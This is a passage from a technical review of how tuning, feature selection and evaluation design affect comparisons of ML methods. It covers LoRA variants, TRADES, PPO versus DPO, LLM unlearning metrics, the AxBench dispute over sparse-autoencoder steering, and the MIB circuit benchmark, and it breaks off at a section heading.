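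Lee and colleagues attribute the shift to the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss changes as the weights move. Where the curvature is high, a large step overshoots the low point, so the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the largest curvature. On Qwen3-0.6B, the curvature at the start of training was about ten times as high for PiSSA as for LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's.

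After tuning, all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other on mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B. PiSSA's inventors had reported a gain of around 10% on school mathematics with a Llama model. In the re-run with Llama-2-7B, LoRA, PiSSA and three other variants were within 0.43 points of each other on mathematics and 1.75 on programming. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) similarly found that some variants led at small learning rates, but that their lead shrank as ordinary LoRA approached its best score. One of these variants was LoRA+, which uses a learning rate 16 times higher for one of the two added matrices.

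These results don't show that every variant is useless. Lee and colleagues tested only models of up to 13 billion parameters, and some small differences depended on the rank. At a rank of 8, DoRA beat LoRA by 1.1 points on mathematics. They also point out that LoRA-One's inventors tuned the learning rate thoroughly and still reported an improvement of about 2%, though the re-run did not include LoRA-One. But a large gain at a single learning rate is weak evidence for a variant. Re-runs of optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights, have raised the same doubt.

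### When to stop training: adversarial training and TRADES

Training length is also a setting. Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool by training it on images that an attack has slightly altered to cause mistakes. TRADES, a later method, balances accuracy on ordinary images against resistance to such attacks, and its reported results were better than those of standard adversarial training.

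Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that a classifier can become less robust to new attacked images if adversarial training continues for too long, and that stopping at the right moment avoids this loss. According to *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey that covers their experiments, the standard method got 43.2% of attacked images wrong shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, and more after that. The reported figure for TRADES, the newer method, was 43.4%, which also required early stopping, so TRADES had no lead when both methods stopped at a good moment.

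Rice and colleagues point out that using test results to choose when to stop training leaks information about the test set. They repeated the procedure with separate validation images and found that the validation curve closely matched the test curve, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from tuning on the test set. The way robustness is measured has since been questioned too, and *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines how TRADES can appear more robust than it is.

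### Preference training: PPO, DPO and the variants of DPO

Developers often train language models on human preferences between answers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first trains a reward model to predict these preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with a higher predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a reward model. By early 2024, DPO and similar methods often had the best results on academic benchmarks, although OpenAI and Anthropic had used PPO for ChatGPT and Claude.

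Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that PPO could do much better on these benchmarks than people had thought. They credit three changes:

- They used large batches.
- They normalised the advantages, which are estimates of how much better an answer was than expected.
- They let the reference model, which keeps the trained model from drifting too far, slowly follow the trained model instead of staying fixed.

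With these changes, PPO beat DPO in all their experiments, which ranged from dialogue to programming. Changing the batch size is ordinary tuning, but a moving reference model changes the algorithm, so the result reflects both better tuning and an improved method. They also report that their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% of a set of competition programming problems, against 16.4% for the 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. The two systems use different base models, so the comparison is weak evidence about PPO itself.

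Other researchers proposed many variants of DPO. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared DPO with seven related methods, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no β and combined preference training with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) in a single stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved supervised fine-tuning to a separate stage, as is usual with DPO, and added β.

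Both changes raised win rates. On a chat benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B, the original ORPO had a win rate of 14.8%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Adding the separate stage raised ORPO to 24.1%, slightly above DPO. In summarising Reddit posts, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, to 87.2%. The other seven methods scored between 90.2% and 92.6%, so without tuning, ASFT would have looked far behind them rather than slightly behind. As with PPO, though, these changes go beyond tuning, because the original ORPO and ASFT had no β to tune.

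Some differences remained after tuning. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO train on the difference between the two answers' scores, while the other four methods push each answer's score up or down separately. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the methods that use the difference had win rates of 19.0% to 21.5% on the ArenaHard benchmark, and the others had 13.5% to 17.3%. Gorbatovski and colleagues say that all methods do about as well as DPO or worse. That is slightly too strong, since SimPO scored 21.5% here and DPO 19.0%, although the confidence intervals overlap.

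In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared DPO with 19 variants without tuning each one. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method, using the same code, data and learning rate, and tested the resulting models on school mathematics problems. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

Li says that the variants used their published default settings, but SimPO's settings look unsuitable. SimPO's loss for a pair of answers is

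L = −log σ(β · d − γ)

where σ is the logistic function and d is the preferred answer's average log-probability per token minus the other answer's. The expression in the bracket is positive only if d exceeds γ/β. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so d had to exceed 5, which makes the preferred answer's tokens on average about 150 times as probable as the other answer's. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) recommends a β of 1.0 or 1.5 and a γ of about 1.2. With those values, d has to exceed only 0.8 to 1.2, a ratio of roughly two to three.

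This probably handicapped SimPO, but the evidence isn't conclusive. With the same β and γ, SimPO came first among the five methods that Li tested on a 7-billion-parameter model, at 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. Nobody has repeated the experiment on the smaller model with only SimPO's settings changed.

Li argues that tuning would probably not change the main conclusion, that the choice of loss function hardly matters. The experiment is too noisy to support that conclusion. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but the difference still missed the strict significance threshold Li set to correct for 19 comparisons. The results can't rule out gains of several points, even for the untuned variants.

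### Sparse autoencoders and a changing standard recipe

The baseline for SAEs has changed over time. The standard SAE minimises its reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features. The penalty keeps the number of active features low, but it also makes them weaker than they should be, which harms the reconstruction. Gated SAEs separate the decision about which features are active from the estimate of their strength. TopK SAEs keep only the k strongest features and need no penalty. The papers introducing these variants compared them with standard SAEs based on a recipe from 2023.

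That recipe came from Anthropic, which has kept working on SAE training and shared early results in its *Circuits Updates* of April 2024, June 2024 and January 2025, the last of which includes a post on optimization techniques for SAEs. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting, so they are a weak basis for a final ranking. But they mean that a method that beats "the standard SAE" could be beating an outdated recipe.

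Better training probably can't remove the whole difference, because part of it comes from the penalty. Lowering the penalty makes the active features stronger, but it also lets more features become active. A fair test therefore has to compare the variants at the same number of active features or across their whole trade-off curves.

### Machine unlearning: comparing methods that have two goals

Machine unlearning removes a capability or particular data from a trained model. A good method removes the target and retains everything else, but these goals conflict. Most methods have settings that make the unlearning stronger or weaker, and each setting puts the method at a different operating point, a position on the trade-off curve between removal and retention.

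Suppose one method removes 90% of the target knowledge and retains 60% of the model's other abilities, while another removes 70% and retains 95%. Neither is better on both goals, so these numbers can't rank the methods. At a weaker setting, the first method might also retain 95%, but it could then remove either more or less than 70%. More tuning doesn't solve this unless the researcher first decides how much retention to require. Choosing the steering strength raises the same problem in AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods.

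Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, equalise retention before they compare removal. They measure both with extraction strength. This is 1 minus the share of an answer that the model has to see before it can complete the rest word for word, so a high score means that the model remembers the text well. They chose this measure because it gave the most consistent results under attacks that try to bring the removed knowledge back. Their procedure has three steps:

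1. They run an unlearning method, which changes the model's weights from θ₀ to θ.
2. They mix the old and new weights, (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, and search for the largest α between 0 and 1 that keeps retention above a chosen share of its original level.
3. They compare how well the mixed models still remember the target texts, where a lower score is better.

The second step partly undoes the unlearning. If a method has badly damaged the model, α has to be small, and much of the target knowledge comes back.

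They tested the procedure on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, trains the model to make the target answers less likely. The KL method adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other texts. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts DPO to use only unwanted answers, and RMU disrupts the activations that the target texts produce. In the test on Llama-2-7B where the methods had to remove 5% of the data, the original model had an extraction strength of 0.828 on the texts to retain and 0.774 on the target texts.

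| Method | Retained texts, before mixing | Target texts, before mixing | Retained texts, after mixing | Target texts, after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.778 | 0.703 |
| RMU | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.711 | 0.403 |
| KL | 0.199 | 0.000 | 0.721 | 0.095 |
| NPO | 0.499 | 0.089 | 0.721 | 0.110 |

Before mixing, gradient ascent ties for the best removal and NPO has the worst, but gradient ascent has also destroyed everything it was supposed to retain. After mixing, gradient ascent removes the least and KL removes the most, with NPO close behind KL.

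The methods retained only roughly the same amount. Gradient ascent retained more than the others, which explains some of its poor removal score but probably not a difference this large. KL and NPO retained the same amount, so their scores are easier to compare, but the difference of 0.015 is too small to be strong evidence that either is better.

The ranking also changes with the model and the wording of the test. On Phi-1.5, a smaller model, gradient ascent had the best removal score of all six methods after mixing, again with 5% of the data to remove. But on paraphrased versions of the target texts, it scored 0.235, almost the same as the original model's 0.237, so it seems to have suppressed the exact wording more than the knowledge.

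The search for settings matters just as much when methods are matched on retention. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the texts to retain, weighted by a parameter λ. Wang and colleagues used λ = 2 in their main comparison, where the method scored 0.339 on the target texts for Llama-2-7B with 5% to remove. In their own tuning results, λ = 4 gives 0.090 in the same case, with slightly better retention. That would have put gradient difference just ahead of KL instead of far behind it. Picking λ from the final scores favours gradient difference a little, and KL might also gain from a separate choice, but using one value for all cases clearly made gradient difference score much worse here.

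Mixing weights can also understate what a method can achieve, because it follows only one path back from a finished run. When Wang and colleagues stopped the KL method's training early, retention after mixing rose from 0.721 to 0.793 and the score on the target texts fell from 0.095 to 0.023. Gradient ascent might gain even more from early stopping, since it kept changing the model long after the model had lost the target texts. Wang and colleagues prefer mixing to tuning for matching retention because mixing takes less compute and gives smoother control. Mixing works well as a common final step, but each method still needs a search for settings that suit the required level of retention.

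The result also depends on how the researcher measures retention. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) tested 12 methods on the removal of hazardous knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, NPO retained about as much general ability as methods that alter activations, but it retained substantially less when the model had to write its own answers. Matching the methods' retention on multiple-choice questions would therefore hide NPO's greater loss of ability on written answers, while matching it on written answers would require tuning NPO to unlearn less. Researchers who use OpenUnlearning, a shared code base for such tests, still have to choose between these measures.

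## Choosing which feature to test: the dispute over steering with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of features without labels, so before tuning it as a baseline for a particular concept, a researcher has to choose which feature represents that concept. With a badly chosen feature, the SAE scores poorly even if it contains a better one. Researchers have argued since January 2025 about whether this happened in AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs steered language models much worse than simpler methods did.

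### Two tasks and 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on the chat versions of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each model. It used 500 concepts for each layer, taken from a public list of labels for the features of Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma-2 models. A language model had written the labels, mostly from texts that activate each feature. Every concept in the benchmark therefore already had an SAE feature assigned to it.

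The concept detection task is to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't, and the score is AUROC, another name for AUC. The steering task is to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

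score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is zero, the score is zero.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give examples of steered answers in *Steering LLMs?*, a reply to AxBench. They amplified a feature for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered correctly, then added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave the answer 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. When they amplified a feature for China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended sights in Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

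### Better selection repairs detection but not steering

In detection, the feature that carried the concept's label had an average AUROC of 0.695. Wu and colleagues cautioned that the feature labels might be poor. They also ran a version that ignored them and used example texts, labelled for whether they contained the concept, to find the feature whose activations best separated the two groups. Its AUROC was 0.917. The best method, difference-in-means (DiffMean), scored 0.942. DiffMean subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

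Choosing the feature from labelled data therefore closes 90% of the gap ((0.917 − 0.695) / (0.942 − 0.695)). DiffMean also needs labelled texts, so anyone who could run it could have chosen the SAE feature this way. For such a user, nearly all of the SAE's deficit in detection came from a handicap in how its feature was chosen.

In steering, the reselected feature scored 0.157, slightly below the 0.165 of the feature chosen by its label. LoRA, trained on examples that contain the concept, scored 0.615. The same repair closes none of that gap. These are the steering scores for some of the other methods:

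| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

ReFT-r1 learns to detect and steer a concept from labelled data. Wu and colleagues introduced it in the same paper that compared it with SAEs, so they had some stake in the result. But they also reported that plain prompting beat it at every layer.

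Wu and colleagues also checked whether their method of steering had handicapped SAEs. In the main experiment, they added a multiple of the feature's decoder vector, which the SAE uses to represent that feature when it reconstructs an activation. Anthropic's best-known steering experiments instead used clamping, which fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value. When Wu and colleagues tried clamping in an ablation, SAEs still performed far behind the leading methods.

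In another adaptation, AxBench steered the 2B chat model with SAEs trained on the base model, whereas the 9B SAEs were trained on the chat model itself. If the mismatch on 2B were the main problem, SAEs should have scored clearly higher on 9B, but they averaged 0.164 on 2B and 0.166 on 9B. The models also differ in size, so this isn't a clean test, but it gives little reason to blame the mismatch for the low scores.

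### The output score

A feature that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) make this the main point of their reply to AxBench, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They distinguish input features, which track what is in the text, from output features, which push the model towards particular words. If they are right, it's unsurprising that AxBench's reselection failed to improve steering, because it picked the feature that best detected the concept.

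Their output score measures how strongly a feature pushes the model towards its own characteristic words:

1. They multiply the feature's decoder vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into predictions (a technique called the logit lens), and keep the 20 tokens with the highest values.
2. They run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with and without strongly amplifying the feature.
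3. In each run, they find which of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest as the next token, and record its rank r and probability p.
4. They compute P = (1 − r/|V|) · p for each run, where |V| is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it.

Because vocabularies are large, the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any token near the top of the ranking. The output score is then roughly how much more likely the feature makes the token it promotes most.

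One feature for hair has an output score of 0.808. When Arad and colleagues steered with it at a suitable strength, the model continued the prompt "She saw" by describing a girl whose hair was a mess. Another feature activates on the word "primary" and has an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it had no visible effect at medium strength, and at high strength the model mostly repeated "school". The feature seems to detect "primary" and help predict what comes next, so a label based on the texts that activate it would be accurate but useless for steering.

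Few of the 2,600 features in Gemma-2 2B and the 4,200 in Gemma-2 9B had both a high input score and a high output score. The input score measures the overlap between a feature's 20 tokens and the tokens that activate it. Input scores were high in the early layers, while high output scores appeared mainly in the last third of the model.

Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by counting how often a feature's 20 tokens appeared in steered text. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Random groups of the same size showed no such improvement. But the selection and the test both favour features that produce the same 20 tokens, so some success was almost guaranteed. AxBench is a better test because its judge checks for the labelled concept and is never given the list of tokens.

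### How much of the gain came from the filter

On AxBench, Arad and colleagues kept the original pairing of concepts and features, and dropped the pairs in which the feature had a low output score. They report a two- to threefold improvement in SAE steering. The comparison covers only the 9B model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, re-run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
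| SAE, re-run, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, re-run, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

A large part of the improvement appeared before any filtering. At layer 31, the SAE's score rose by 0.330 in total, and the unfiltered re-run accounted for 0.247 of that, or 75%. At layer 20, it accounted for 29%. The strictest filter raised the score to 1.9 times the unfiltered result at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31.

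Arad and colleagues note that their unfiltered scores are higher than the published ones, and suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could be the reason. They had to sample new instructions because Wu and colleagues had not released theirs. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and sampled the model's answers less randomly.

Arad and colleagues also averaged the ratings differently from AxBench, which computes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer and then averages the results. They averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers, then took the harmonic mean of those averages. Suppose one answer gets 0 for the concept and 2 for the other two ratings, and another gets 0 for the instruction and 2 for the other two. AxBench's method gives both answers 0, so the average is 0. With the other method, the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, and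 the score is 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the score, because the harmonic mean is concave. Nobody has measured how much this difference contributed to the higher unfiltered scores.

The scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting are taken from AxBench, with its original judge, instructions and averaging. The new set-up alone raised an unfiltered SAE's score by 0.102 at one layer and 0.247 at the other, so it might have raised the other methods' scores too. At layer 31, the filtered SAE leads ReFT-r1 by only 0.069. Arad and colleagues count this as first place among methods that work on activations, but re-running ReFT-r1 could easily reverse it. They also write that the SAE reached 90.7% of the best such method's score at layer 20, but that is its share of the score for LoRA, which they don't count in this group. Its share of ReFT-r1's score is 86.7%.

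Re-running at least the prompting baseline would have been cheap, since it needs no training and the judge's ratings for all the SAE results cost $65.

### The concepts that the filter removes

When a pair fails the threshold, the filter also removes its concept from the SAE's average, but the averages for LoRA and prompting still include all 500 concepts. The filtered SAE is therefore scored on the concepts it handles best. In Arad and colleagues' tests across all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features.

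The filter is useful to someone who has many features and wants to know which ones will steer. Computing the output score takes about six seconds per feature and needs no labelled data, so they have no reason to skip it. The filter is less useful to someone who needs to steer towards one particular concept. If the feature labelled with that concept fails the threshold, they learn that it probably won't work, but they still have to find another.

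The official leaderboard in Stanford NLP's *AxBench* repository now lists "SAE (filtered)" alongside methods scored on every concept. The filtered SAE averages 0.508, just below ReFT-r1 at 0.543. But the SAE's average covers only the two 9B layers, where the gap is smaller because ReFT-r1 averages 0.516. Newer methods have moved ahead of both. RePS, which trains steering on preferences between answers, averages 0.720. HyperSteer, which uses a separate network to generate the steering vectors, averages 0.917 over two settings, slightly above prompting's 0.903 in the same two.

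### A re-run with the original scoring

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the output-score filter with AxBench's official code on Gemma-2 2B, layer 20. They scored 500 pairs without a filter, then applied different filters to the same generated texts and ratings. They plotted the average score against coverage, the share of pairs kept, so readers can compare filters that keep the same number of concepts.

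With the original scoring and no filter, the SAE scored 0.140, about as low as the 0.151 that Wu and colleagues reported in AxBench for the same layer.

The output-score filter didn't help. Liu and colleagues' own filter uses an AI agent to investigate what activates a feature and what the feature makes the model write. A judge then predicts from the agent's findings whether the feature will steer well. With this filter, the area under the curve of score against coverage was 23.2% higher than with no filter and 30.5% higher than with the output-score filter, which implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter.

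This comparison is much cleaner than one that copies scores from another paper, but it may handicap the output-score filter. The filter's inventors reported their AxBench results on the 9B model. Liu and colleagues tested it only on 2B, and they say their result does not disprove the one on 9B. They too were comparing their own new method with an older one, outside the setting where the older one had done well.

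Liu and colleagues also tested the rule that Arad and colleagues used for choosing the steering strength. AxBench picks the strength that gets the best ratings on five practice instructions. Arad and colleagues divided the count of the feature's 20 tokens by perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text looks to a language model, and picked the strength with the highest ratio. On 2B, the ratio rule averaged 0.105 and AxBench's rule averaged 0.140. Liu and colleagues point out that some difference is inevitable, since AxBench's rule uses the same kind of ratings as the final score. The ratio rule could also choose very high strengths, but on 2B the score fell at strengths above 2. Arad and colleagues may therefore have handicapped their own method by using the ratio rule, although nobody has tested the two rules against each other on 9B.

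Even with the better filter, the gain is small in absolute terms. A 23.2% improvement raises the average score from 0.140 to about 0.17, while prompting scored 0.731 at this layer in AxBench.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels as well as the features. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that matched the tags. A feature predicts a tag if it is active on more than a chosen share of the post's tokens. The quality of the match is a calibrated F1 score:

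F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + c·FP + FN), with c = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, FP is the number where it predicts a tag that isn't there, and FN is the number of tagged posts it misses. π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a constant that makes scores for rare and common tags comparable.

Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001, which penalizes false positives heavily. For example, if a tag is on 100 of 10,000 posts and a feature predicts it on 60 of those and 10 others, the ordinary F1 score (c = 1) is 0.71. With π₀ at 0.001, c is about 10, so each false positive counts about ten times as much and the score falls to 0.46. The highest scores therefore go to features that rarely fire on other topics.

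They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs. They tested these on Gemma-2 9B at layers 17 and 32. To limit overfitting, they tuned the procedure only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, and reserved layer 17 and the other four forums for testing.

With tags from several of the forums, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but below prompting. The paper's title says that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". That does not hold for prompting, the simplest baseline, but it may hold for DiffMean, which scored 0.322 and 0.158 on the 9B model in AxBench.

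### Testing the rebuttal by the same standard

The LoRA figure comes from AxBench, so LoRA steered towards AxBench's 500 concepts while the SAE steered towards Stack Exchange tags. Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that the tags were easier. Prompting doesn't use the SAE, yet its score also rose with the new labels. They say this may be because the model understands simpler labels better, and LoRA's score might have risen for the same reason. Without a LoRA run on the tags, the apparent tie is weak evidence about which method steers better.

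The selection also favours the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best-matched pairs out of a very large number, so the test covers concepts for which the SAE happens to have a good feature. They ranked the pairs by how well they matched the tags, not by how well they steered in the final test. But they had tuned parts of the procedure for steering on some of the forums, and they didn't make a similar selection of concepts to suit the rival methods.

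Their comparison with prompting is much fairer, because both methods used the same tags and instructions. SAE steering nearly matched prompting on the concept rating alone but scored lower overall. So the features brought the intended topic into the text, but they harmed fluency or instruction-following more than prompting did. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model. They suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline because developers train chat models to follow instructions. But someone who just wants a model to talk about baseball can use prompting, which works better, so it belongs in the comparison.

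To help separate the effect of feature choice from that of label choice, Jørgensen and Hansen also tested the features their procedure had selected with the original public labels. These features still steered better than randomly chosen ones with labels from the same source. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from selecting better features, although the selected features may also have had clearer labels than the random ones.

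The same series of checks fits poorly with Arad and colleagues' explanation. Removing the output score from the procedure lowered performance only modestly, so features chosen almost entirely for how well they detected a concept still steered well. In AxBench, choosing the best detector hadn't helped at all. Jørgensen and Hansen find their result surprising, since a feature that correlates with a topic needn't cause the model to write about it. Several differences between their procedure and AxBench's reselection might explain the conflicting results. Theirs penalised false positives heavily, covered only common tags and could discard every concept without a good match, while AxBench had to find a feature for all 500. They also used much wider SAEs (about 131,000 features) at other layers. No experiment has tested these differences one at a time.

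AxBench's judge sometimes missed the concept, which would understate SAE steering. For example, it gave 0 to a steered answer about cavalry that mentioned a horse. In a small trial, students rated some aspects more generously than the judge did, but the trial found no clear bias between methods. However, Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't get SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B to steer well, so the result may be specific to Gemma.

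### One strength for all features, or one for each?

Jørgensen and Hansen also criticise the choice of steering strength in AxBench. They write that Wu and colleagues selected one value for all features, and that different features need different values. Using a single strength would be a handicap, since a strength that has little effect with one feature can make the model produce nonsense with another.

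But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, using five of its ten instructions and scoring the result on the other five. Arad and colleagues split the instructions the same way. The criticism therefore appears to rest on a misreading.

Jørgensen and Hansen's own results also suggest that AxBench's choice of strength wasn't the main handicap. They tested 100 random features with the original public labels, chose a strength for each one, and describe AxBench's published scores as largely consistent with theirs. If the choice of strength had been the main handicap, their scores should have been much higher.

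They did choose the strength more carefully in one respect. They used 20 instructions per pair, and repeatedly chose the strength on 15 and tested it on the other five. AxBench based each choice on only five answers, which is noisier, so it may sometimes have picked a poor strength by chance. This would also have affected DiffMean and other methods whose strength AxBench tuned.

The three experiments also each amplify the feature in a different way. AxBench adds a multiple of the decoder vector to the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp the feature and add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The formula in Arad and colleagues' paper has no such correction, so that part is lost, which could harm the model's answers even before any steering.

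### What each design can answer

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they chose features and concepts for different purposes.

| Design | How the feature is chosen | Which concepts count | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, original feature | By its automatic label | All 500 | How well do SAEs steer with the labels that are available? |
| AxBench, reselected feature | Best detector on labelled texts | All 500 | Does the best detector of a concept also steer towards it? |
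| Arad and colleagues | By its label, if the output score is high enough | Those whose feature passes | Can users tell in advance which features will steer well? |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Best match with a tag, if the output score is high enough | The best-matching tags | Do SAEs contain some features that steer well towards known topics? |

A safety researcher who wants to steer a model towards honesty, for example, starts with the concept and needs to find the best feature for it. For this user, AxBench tests the right set of concepts but may use the wrong feature, and both replies leave out concepts that the SAE handles badly. The size of the handicap in steering is therefore unknown. The usual measure, the share of the gap closed, doesn't work here because the re-run SAE and the original rivals were scored on different concepts.

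A direct test would keep all 500 concepts and search for a better feature for each one. The experimenter could use labelled texts to make a shortlist, drop features with low output scores, and try the rest on practice instructions. The final score would have to come from new instructions. LoRA, DiffMean and prompting would have to run on the same concepts and instructions, with the same judge and averaging rule.

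Such a test might also have to allow more than one feature per concept. SAEs often split a concept among several features, and Arad and colleagues acknowledge that steering with only one is a limitation of their method. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several steering methods and tasks, that taking the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best way to select them. Features pointing in a similar direction to a probe tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that adding these related features could improve the selection. But finding the probe's direction requires labelled data, which a user could also use to train ReFT-r1 or LoRA.

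## Shared test harnesses and the adaptations they impose

The dispute over SAE steering is hard to settle partly because the teams scored their methods with different concepts, instructions, judges and averaging rules. A test harness avoids this problem. It is shared code that runs several methods on the same models and data and scores them by the same rule. Its designers make five decisions, and each one removes a different source of handicaps:

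1. They fix the models and data. Nobody can then test a new method on easy examples and compare it with an old score from harder ones.
2. They define an interface, meaning the inputs that every method receives and the form its output must take. An experimenter can't quietly withhold an input from one method.
3. They set a tuning rule, such as a separate validation set or a common training budget, which limits unequal searches for good settings.
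4. They write one scoring rule, so a difference in scores can't come from a different judge or a different way of averaging.
5. They decide who submits the runs. If inventors can enter their own methods, a rival with little reason to run those methods well no longer has to do it.

### How MIB tests circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find where a model represents a known concept. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and a small model that they trained to contain a known circuit. The main tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each task has training data, validation data for tuning, a public test set and a private test set.

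Both tracks replace some of a model's activations with activations from a second, "counterfactual" prompt. In one IOI example, Nick and John visit a car dealership and Nick offers someone a nail. In the counterfactual prompt for the circuit track, Bob makes the offer, so neither name is the right answer. Mueller and colleagues fix the counterfactual prompt for every example because it partly defines the task. For instance, swapping one name for a random name tests how the model selects the right name over a random one, rather than how it produces a name at all.

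To enter the circuit track, a researcher submits an importance score for every component or connection, or else nine circuits of different sizes. The harness replaces everything outside a circuit C and computes its faithfulness:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model favors the correct answer over the counterfactual one, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A circuit with f = 1 has the same m as the whole network. f can exceed 1, for example when the circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer.

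The size of a circuit normally depends on a threshold that the experimenter picks. To avoid this choice, Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, and calculate two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, so zero is best. If f is 0.5 over the lower half of the size range and 1.5 over the upper half, the CPR is 1.0, the same as for circuits that match the model perfectly, but the CMD is 0.5.

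These are CMD scores for some of the methods:

| Method | How it works | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, colour questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | Replaces each connection's activation and measures the effect | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | Estimates that effect from a gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Averages gradients at several points between the two prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
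| Uniform gradient sampling | Learns which connections to keep | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | Scores single neurons instead of connections | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Information flow routes | Compares what one component writes with what the next one reads | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average. On the model with a known circuit, one version separated true connections from false ones with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random scores. Mueller and colleagues didn't test ACDC, so their results can't settle the 2023 comparison between ACDC and the converted baselines. But they suggest that a gradient method that scores connections directly would have been a much stronger baseline than the converted HISP.

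### How MIB tests for known concepts

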